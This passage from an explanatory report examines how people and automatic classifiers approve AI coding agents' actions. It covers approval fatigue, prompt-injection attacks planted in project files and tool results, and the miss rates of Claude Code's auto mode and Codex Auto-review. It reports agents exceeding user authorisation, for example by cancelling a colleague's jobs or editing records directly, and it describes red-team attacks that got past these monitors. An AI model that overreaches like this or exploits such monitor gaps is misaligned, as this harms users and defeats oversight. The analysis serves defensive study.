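Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of them early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but it suggests that testers late in a session were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a routine one.

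The decline may not mean that individual testers became less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with others who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose its position.

### How far the result applies to real work

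The experiment could have made people seem worse at catching dangerous actions than they are. The testers were working in unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own to lose. Marek knows which folder holds his only copy of the address data, so a command that deleted it would probably alarm him. A tester might assume that the files didn't matter, or that the organisers had made the environment safe.

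Other features of the test could have made people do better than they would at work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which often makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the harmless-looking repair in 0DIN's demonstration. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, so the 13.6% figure is better read as evidence that people miss most dangerous commands in a long run of prompts than as a precise rate for developers at work.

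Giving each tester one dangerous prompt is realistic, since such prompts are rare, but it doesn't show whether a careful minority would catch nearly every dangerous command or everyone would catch one occasionally. If an attacker made ten attempts against each person, and everyone had an independent 13.6% chance of noticing each attempt, about 77% of people would notice at least one. If the same 13.6% of people noticed every attempt and the rest noticed none, the figure would stay at 13.6%. The difference matters to a company because a person who notices the fourth attempt can at least report the first three.

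Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. This omission matters less than usual because the testers clearly weren't refusing much, but it makes the comparison with the classifier incomplete.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. It makes sense to ask for the same confirmation of the results on dangerous commands, because Anthropic sells the product that did much better than people.

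### Why people did better in two other experiments

Two independent studies found much higher rates of refusal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent, and 20 of them saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. In Yan's study, people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and 34 of them had to approve or deny every action.

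| Experiment | Requests that should have been refused | Share people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The biggest difference is probably how common unsafe requests were. They made up half of the requests in the first experiment, so attentive participants would soon have learned to expect trouble. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester could answer dozens of prompts without meeting an unsafe one, which is much closer to ordinary work. The volunteers and Yan's participants also only had to judge the agent's actions, while Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study.

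The volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. At that pace, a developer with 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes answering them. Even so, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 91.7% of the safe ones. Some unsafe requests were hard to recognise from the prompt alone, such as one to send an approved recipient a file containing data the user had said not to share.

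Yan's study tested a milder problem, in which the assistant attempted seven unwanted actions beyond its task without any attacker involved. These included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. One action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was so harmless that 30 of the 34 people approved it. They refused 68% of the requests for the other six. People can evidently use a prompt well when it describes the action in plain language, the requests are few and a good share of them should be refused.

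Anthropic's result is closer to the 8.6% of people who noticed the attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment. The participants in that experiment were also working on something else at the time.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can show which requests get attention, but they can't measure how often people catch an attack. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, who could pick more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

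Nearly half of survey respondents say they read permission prompts carefully, yet fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Part of the gap may be due to respondents overstating their care, but the two groups are different, and a person can read a command without seeing what is wrong with it. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when the harmful step looks like a different kind of request, such as running a project's setup script.

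In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and compared how carefully each one reviewed agent-written code with how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These actions included running destructive commands, reading secrets and using the internet or connected tools.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. How carefully someone reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how they treat permission prompts. This matters because an action such as sending a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the finished code.

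The 61% includes developers who often approved just one of the seven types without close review, so it can sound worse than it is. For any single type, the share of all respondents who did this was much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Still, 21% is a lot for secrets, which many of the attacks on coding agents targeted.

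Wu and colleagues warn against treating every such approval as a mistake, because a quick yes can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. A developer who has run the same tests all week, on code nobody else can change, gains little from rereading the command. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers didn't try to recruit a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

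Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

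The survey doesn't show why. Some of these developers may rely on watching the agent and stepping in, as 57% of all respondents said they do. Few could easily check afterwards whether an approval was a mistake, because only 20% kept or examined records of what their agents had done.

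## Why do capable people miss the signs?

Research on security warnings and on people who oversee agents suggests four explanations for careless approvals. People may see too many requests, be focused on the job, lack the information to judge, or trust the agent for the wrong reasons. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who had heard of security problems with agents weren't more careful than the rest. The four causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may not address the others.

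### Warnings that most people heed

People don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to about 25 million security warnings. Some warnings concerned sites known for malware or phishing, and others appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's certificate, which is a digital proof of identity.

| Type of warning | Share users clicked past in Firefox | Share users clicked past in Chrome |
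|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies made people look much more careless. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked past certificate warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments with agents may have the same bias.

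The malware and phishing warnings had the advantages of being nearly always right, filling the whole page, and making it easier to leave than to continue. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, because a legitimate site that is set up incorrectly also triggers them.

That doesn't explain why Chrome users clicked past twice as many certificate warnings as Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, since 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The design of the warning probably explains some of the rest. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

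An agent's permission prompt has few of the advantages of a phishing warning. It usually appears for a harmless command, and approving takes less effort than refusing.

### Too many requests

Android phones once listed an app's permissions, such as reading text messages or using the camera, on the last screen before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported that 17.5% of 308 users surveyed said they had looked at this list the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

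Three of the ten who knew about the permissions list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps asked for permissions, and one participant gradually stopped worrying about location tracking because so many apps requested it. These accounts are consistent with habituation, though three people are too few to show how common it is.

Repetition may also have contributed to Chrome's high click-through rate for certificate warnings. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome users saw 43 times as many certificate warnings as phishing warnings.

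Capable people miss some signs because they have learned sensibly from experience. A person who has seen 50 false alarms has good reason to expect another, but the rare true alarm may look just like the false ones. Approval fatigue, where people approve requests with little attention because there are so many, can develop in the same way.

Research on coding agents also suggests habituation. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data approved more pull requests with practice. But neither study measured attention directly, and both results have other possible explanations. The evidence for habituation is therefore strong for warnings in general but less certain for approvals of an agent's work.

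### Attention on the job

People also miss attacks when they see very few requests. Li and colleagues gave each of their 303 participants only three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Their platform, HAT-Lab, has nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report, answering email and comparing travel options. Each scenario included an attack on the agent. In the hiring task, for example, planted text in one applicant's CV led the agent to overstate that person's qualifications. The participants didn't know about the attacks and were trying to find the best candidate, so their position was much like Dana's when she compares bids.

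Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The weakest was a notice at the start of the session, and the next was a small reminder beside every reply from the agent. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, which participants had to acknowledge before continuing. The researchers later asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

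| Warning | Group size in the paper's text | Group size in its tables | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 103 | 60 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% |

The two sets of group sizes can't both be right. The sizes in the tables fit the paper's overall rate of 14.1%, while those in the text would give about 17.8%. But the text also says the researchers randomly assigned people to balanced groups, and groups of 183, 60 and 60 are not balanced. The groups may therefore have differed in ways other than the warning they saw.

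The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks rather than people. In another table, 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances. If everyone who saw the same warning had been equally likely to notice, about 107 people would have noticed at least one attack. The lower count suggests that a more alert minority made many of the detections.

Stronger warnings probably helped, although the difference between the reminder and the alert is small enough to be due to chance. Even with the alert, people noticed nothing in three quarters of the tasks, and only 17.2% of users correctly identified the attack. The 2.7% given in the paper's summary seems to be the figure for the group that saw only the notice at the start.

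Li and colleagues mainly blame absorption in the task, which they call "task-focused tunneling". In the group given the weakest warning, only 24% of people said they had noticed it. One participant explained missing the alerts by saying, "I was more focused on solving problems". Tunneling is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by varying how absorbing the tasks were. Stress doesn't seem to have been the cause, since people who found a task stressful noticed about as often as those who didn't.

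The paper also argues that people recognise risky tasks but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of these attacks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people answering the published sample questionnaire learn about the manipulation before they rate how serious it is, so the ratings don't show what they thought while they were working.

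Watching an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the rest.

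People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when they oversaw the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference could be due to chance, but their comments suggest a possible reason for it. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

They still avoided more of the manipulation when overseeing the agent. Results improved for ten of the 16 designs, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. The paper's count of 14 improvements includes the four ties.

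The agent probably deserves much of the credit. In an earlier test without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people oversaw the recordings, they avoided the manipulation 91% to 100% of the time for those 11 designs but only 25% to 82% for the other five. So people did worst on the designs where the agent was most likely to leave the decision to them. On four of those five, they still did better than people working alone.

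### Information the person doesn't have

Marek could read a permission prompt carefully and still approve a harmful command, because the prompt may not tell him enough. The Android study found this problem even with a permission list written for ordinary users. Only eight of 302 people correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. One permission let an app make phone calls, but Android showed it under a large heading about services that cost money. Almost as many people thought it allowed credit card charges as knew it allowed calls.

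In HAT-Lab, the alert seemed to help most when people could easily check the agent's work. In the cover-letter task, where a strange spelling was visible in the letter itself, people noticed something in 6.3% of cases with the notice at the start and 40% with the alert. In the travel task, the agent quoted a falsely high fare for one company, and people had to look elsewhere to find out that it was wrong. There the figure rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The tables suggest that only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15% is three people.

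*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail where programmers' checking fails. In the study, 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. The faults imitated ordinary mistakes, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people catch attacks.

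In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Participants had to find the mistake in the code or think to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Across the 71 tasks with hidden faults and a recorded outcome, participants did the following:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
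|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone made some effort, but many didn't know which check would reveal the problem. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't recognise what it meant.

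An agent's final answer can also contain a guess that people miss. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In the study of manipulative websites, 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

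Nobody had tried to hide these problems from the person overseeing the agent. An attacker, though, can choose an action that leaves almost nothing to see, as in EchoLeak, where reading more carefully wouldn't have revealed where the data went.

### Trust in a plausible process

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. Researchers worried about how well people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation turns workers into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the system fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less when it is usually reliable.

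A process that looks sensible can create the same misplaced trust. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished answers using different summaries of its work. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

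The third study tested a display that combined such a list with links to the evidence. Another 12 people judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with a standard record of the agent's actions. They knew that checking was their job and had about five minutes per answer, so neither too many requests nor a competing task can explain their mistakes.

Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. People recognised wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more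 explanation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

Confidence was also a poor guide in the programming study. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the hidden fault. Time was more informative, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Warnings can increase trust in the agent. In HAT-Lab, people who saw a reminder or alert but missed the attack often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One participant said an alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". People may take a warning as a sign that someone is watching for danger.

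Li and colleagues also found that participants noticed something in 23% of tasks where they had little trust in the agent's work and 7% of tasks where they had more. This doesn't prove that distrust helps people find attacks, because participants reported their trust after the task, and seeing something odd would naturally lower it. People who noticed an attack had begun the study with slightly less trust on average, but in another analysis in the same paper, initial trust didn't predict noticing.

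### What skill and training can change

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other people. The gap was three to four percentage points with each kind of warning. In one coding task, none of the professionals noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but assume that the agent worked honestly.

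That could well happen, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives no significance test for these gaps, which are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also gave the medical and software tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts may have faced attacks that were harder to spot. It is safer to conclude that expertise gave people no clear protection in this experiment.

Programming skill seemed to help people find faulty code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company's most frequent users of agents may not be its best reviewers.

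Technical skill may not make people more willing to heed a warning. Akhawe and Felt treated Linux use as a rough sign of technical skill and found that Linux users clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked past 9%. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so this is only weak evidence that technical people take more risks.

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing a reminder or alert, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But these people probably needed the training least, because they had already noticed an attack. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone became better at spotting the next attack.

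The programming study offers better evidence because it measured what people did after feedback. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, then did three more tasks. They fixed 27.8% of hidden faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds, but more of their checks revealed the fault in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which people at work have less reason to expect.

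Training can help most by teaching people what to check and what not to take as proof. Dana could learn that a supplier's quotation may contain text aimed at her agent, and Marek could learn that a project's passing tests don't make it safe. But training can't reduce the number of prompts Marek receives or show Dana an email that her agent sent without telling her. It also can't give either of them much spare attention while they're trying to finish a job.

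The extra care may not last long either. In the programming study, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent got one task right in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this as suggestive. If attention fades that quickly, an annual training session will do little for a developer whose agent has worked properly for months.

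## Can an automatic check replace the person's click?

If people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, a company can have a model approve commands instead. In the August experiment, Anthropic's permission classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Auto mode, which relies on this classifier, became the default on several Claude Code plans that month. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the usual starting mode on every plan, so Marek gets it unless he chooses another.

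### How auto mode decides

Suppose Marek asks his agent to set up the barcode project in auto mode. Whenever a tool returns a file, web page or other content, a separate detector scans it for attempts to take over the agent. If the detector finds one, the agent still reads the text, but the software adds a warning to treat it as suspect and stick to what Marek asked for.

Before the agent acts, the software checks whether the action needs review. Reading and searching usually don't. Neither do edits to most files in the project folder, because Marek can inspect them later in the change history. Actions covered by his standing permissions also skip review, but auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing every Python program.

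Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if this stage allows it. Otherwise, a second stage looks at the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, permission prompts return, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Marek would therefore have good reason to assume a false alarm, even if the real cause was a stranger's text steering the agent.

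### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives Marek's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had already agreed.

It also removes tool results, since planted text usually arrives in them. If the barcode project's notes led the agent to try to send Marek's passwords to an outsider, the classifier would see only Marek's request to set up a project and the agent's attempt to send out his passwords, which should be enough for it to refuse.

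With this design, the classifier may lack information it needs. If Marek asks the agent to cancel his old job on a shared computer, the classifier may receive only a job number, without anything to show whose job it is. Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs and found that adding explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, where an agent does more than the user authorised. Giving it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

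The classifier now also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, the instruction file. If that includes the CLAUDE.md file in a downloaded project, text written by a stranger could reach the classifier after all.

### Two kinds of error

Besides letting dangerous actions through, which the miss rate measures, a checker can block harmless ones. The share of harmless actions it blocks is its false-positive rate. Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

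| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can clear harmless ones but can't catch dangerous ones that the first stage let through. Adding it therefore cut false positives from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions and more than doubled the number of dangerous actions missed.

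The 17% miss rate comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up this pull request" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. An attacker could exploit this weakness, because a request like "get this project running" can seem to permit almost any step in the setup notes.

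The current rules are stricter. To lift a block, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That seems the right approach for leaks, since it rules out approvals based on a misreading of what the user agreed to.

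### A test built on vague requests

An independent test in April produced a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 maintenance requests, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared computer. Many were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel the stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers that also included a colleague's job.

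The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' answer key, 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their figure covers the whole system, including file edits that never reach the classifier. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the underlying records instead. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 were edits of this kind, and all went through. The classifier judged the other 91 and missed 64 (70.3%).

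Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the benchmark's harder cases. A person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 cases as overreach, while the benchmark deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, though it is still a good reason not to give an agent vague instructions on a shared system.

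### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex agent asks for approval before acting outside its sandbox. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to a second Codex agent instead of answering them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees tool results and the main agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything.

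OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic. OpenAI's reviewer is more likely to find out whose job the agent is about to cancel, but text planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer.

Codex interrupts the agent after its automatic reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it. OpenAI says the reviewer can also approve a high-risk action on its own if it judges that the user has given enough authorisation. It could therefore misread consent, as Anthropic's classifier does.

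In tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and 0.7% of prompt-injected actions that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The miss rate for prompt injection rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. With Auto-review, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. But OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind to offer guarantees.

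### Rules that nobody stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on another coding agent, Qwen Code. They recorded each action and the checker's decision. Then they resubmitted the same actions with a sentence added to the user's request that said exactly which targets the agent could change. For example, the sentence might limit a clean-up to the user's own files for one project.

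| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 unauthorised actions. Its checker judged the same 24 in three rounds and missed 10, 13 and 16 of them, so its results also varied from round to round.

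The added sentence helped because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor earlier tool results, so a checker could only have applied them by guessing. Much of the 81% in the earlier test probably has the same cause, since that test used the same tasks.

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that Marek may know that certain files belong to a colleague, which a classifier can't know unless someone says so. But he can say so once at the start instead of through dozens of later approvals. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the limits stated in a sentence at the start of each, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Real users would do less well, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key.

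Even with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer in one run still approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It usually gave as a reason that the action was small or reversible.

### Tests against attackers

These vague requests involved no attacker. Yang and colleagues also made 732 runs with planted instructions, but none produced an unauthorised action for the checkers to judge. Evidence on attacks has to come from other sources, and Anthropic commissioned much of it.

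Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks suggests a general improvement, but Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

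Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tested the complete products in July. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

| Product and mode | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, prompts skipped | Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average |
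| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto mode explains little of Claude Code's strong result. Even with prompts skipped, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which would be two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, leaving the extra layers almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps, because Auto-review reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720.

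The comparison between companies is less certain. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks that it had tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current product. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes how a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in August. One attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of another worked in three and four of five. Rehberger cautions that such small samples don't give a general success rate, but the successful runs show that auto mode doesn't stop every attack, despite the 0% result on 72 scenarios.

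### Do two models make the same mistakes?

The agent and its checker are often similar models from the same company, and in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code they were the same model. If the agent takes "the stale jobs" to include a colleague's jobs, a similar model reading the same request could easily agree.

A stronger checker from the same company didn't fix this. Out of 84 cases, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82, and out of 35, Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

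The researchers also had nine models from several companies judge the same set of actions. Even the model that caught the most unauthorised actions missed 29% of them. This suggests that the main problem is the missing rules, not similarity between the models. The study didn't test whether a checker makes fewer errors when it comes from a different company than the agent, so the worry about shared mistakes is reasonable but unproven.

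Giving the checker different information may help more than changing the model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system that runs a command first, gives the approving model a report of its effects, such as access to passwords or changes that would take effect later, and keeps the result only if the model approves. This would suit a command like the one that runs the barcode project's tests, because it is hard to tell from its wording what it will do.

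### Where a person should still look

Whether a classifier is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, which few users seem to do.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises manual review for the riskiest work, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm. The controlled experiment with testers is stronger evidence for the classifier.

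Replacing the click can also leave people knowing less about what their agents did. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. The pull requests would show the finished code, but not necessarily everything the agent had done in seven hours. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but the list won't include a harmful action that the classifier allowed.

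This loss is small for someone who approves prompts by reflex, since they don't learn much from them anyway. But if Marek had watched the barcode project's setup, he might remember that it contacted an unfamiliar site, which could help him work out later how his passwords leaked.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Its documentation says auto mode shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advised using the mode in isolated environments, which limits the damage when the classifier is wrong.

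Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. Engineers at Nuro and at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, keep control of messages to other people. These satisfied customers appear in an article on Anthropic's site, so they aren't a representative sample, but their limits are sensible. A rule about messages would have helped Dana, because her agent would have had to ask before emailing the rival prices to the dishonest bidder.

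With routine approvals gone, Dana might see only a few such requests a week and have time to read them. That could reduce approval fatigue, although none of these evaluations measured whether people judge the remaining prompts better.

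## How can an approval be designed so that it means something?

More time to read a request helps Dana only if the request includes what she needs to know. Suppose her agent asks for approval before emailing a supplier. For her approval to mean anything, the request has to describe the email truthfully, she has to be able to judge whether it should go out, and the software has to send only that email.

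### A description the agent doesn't write

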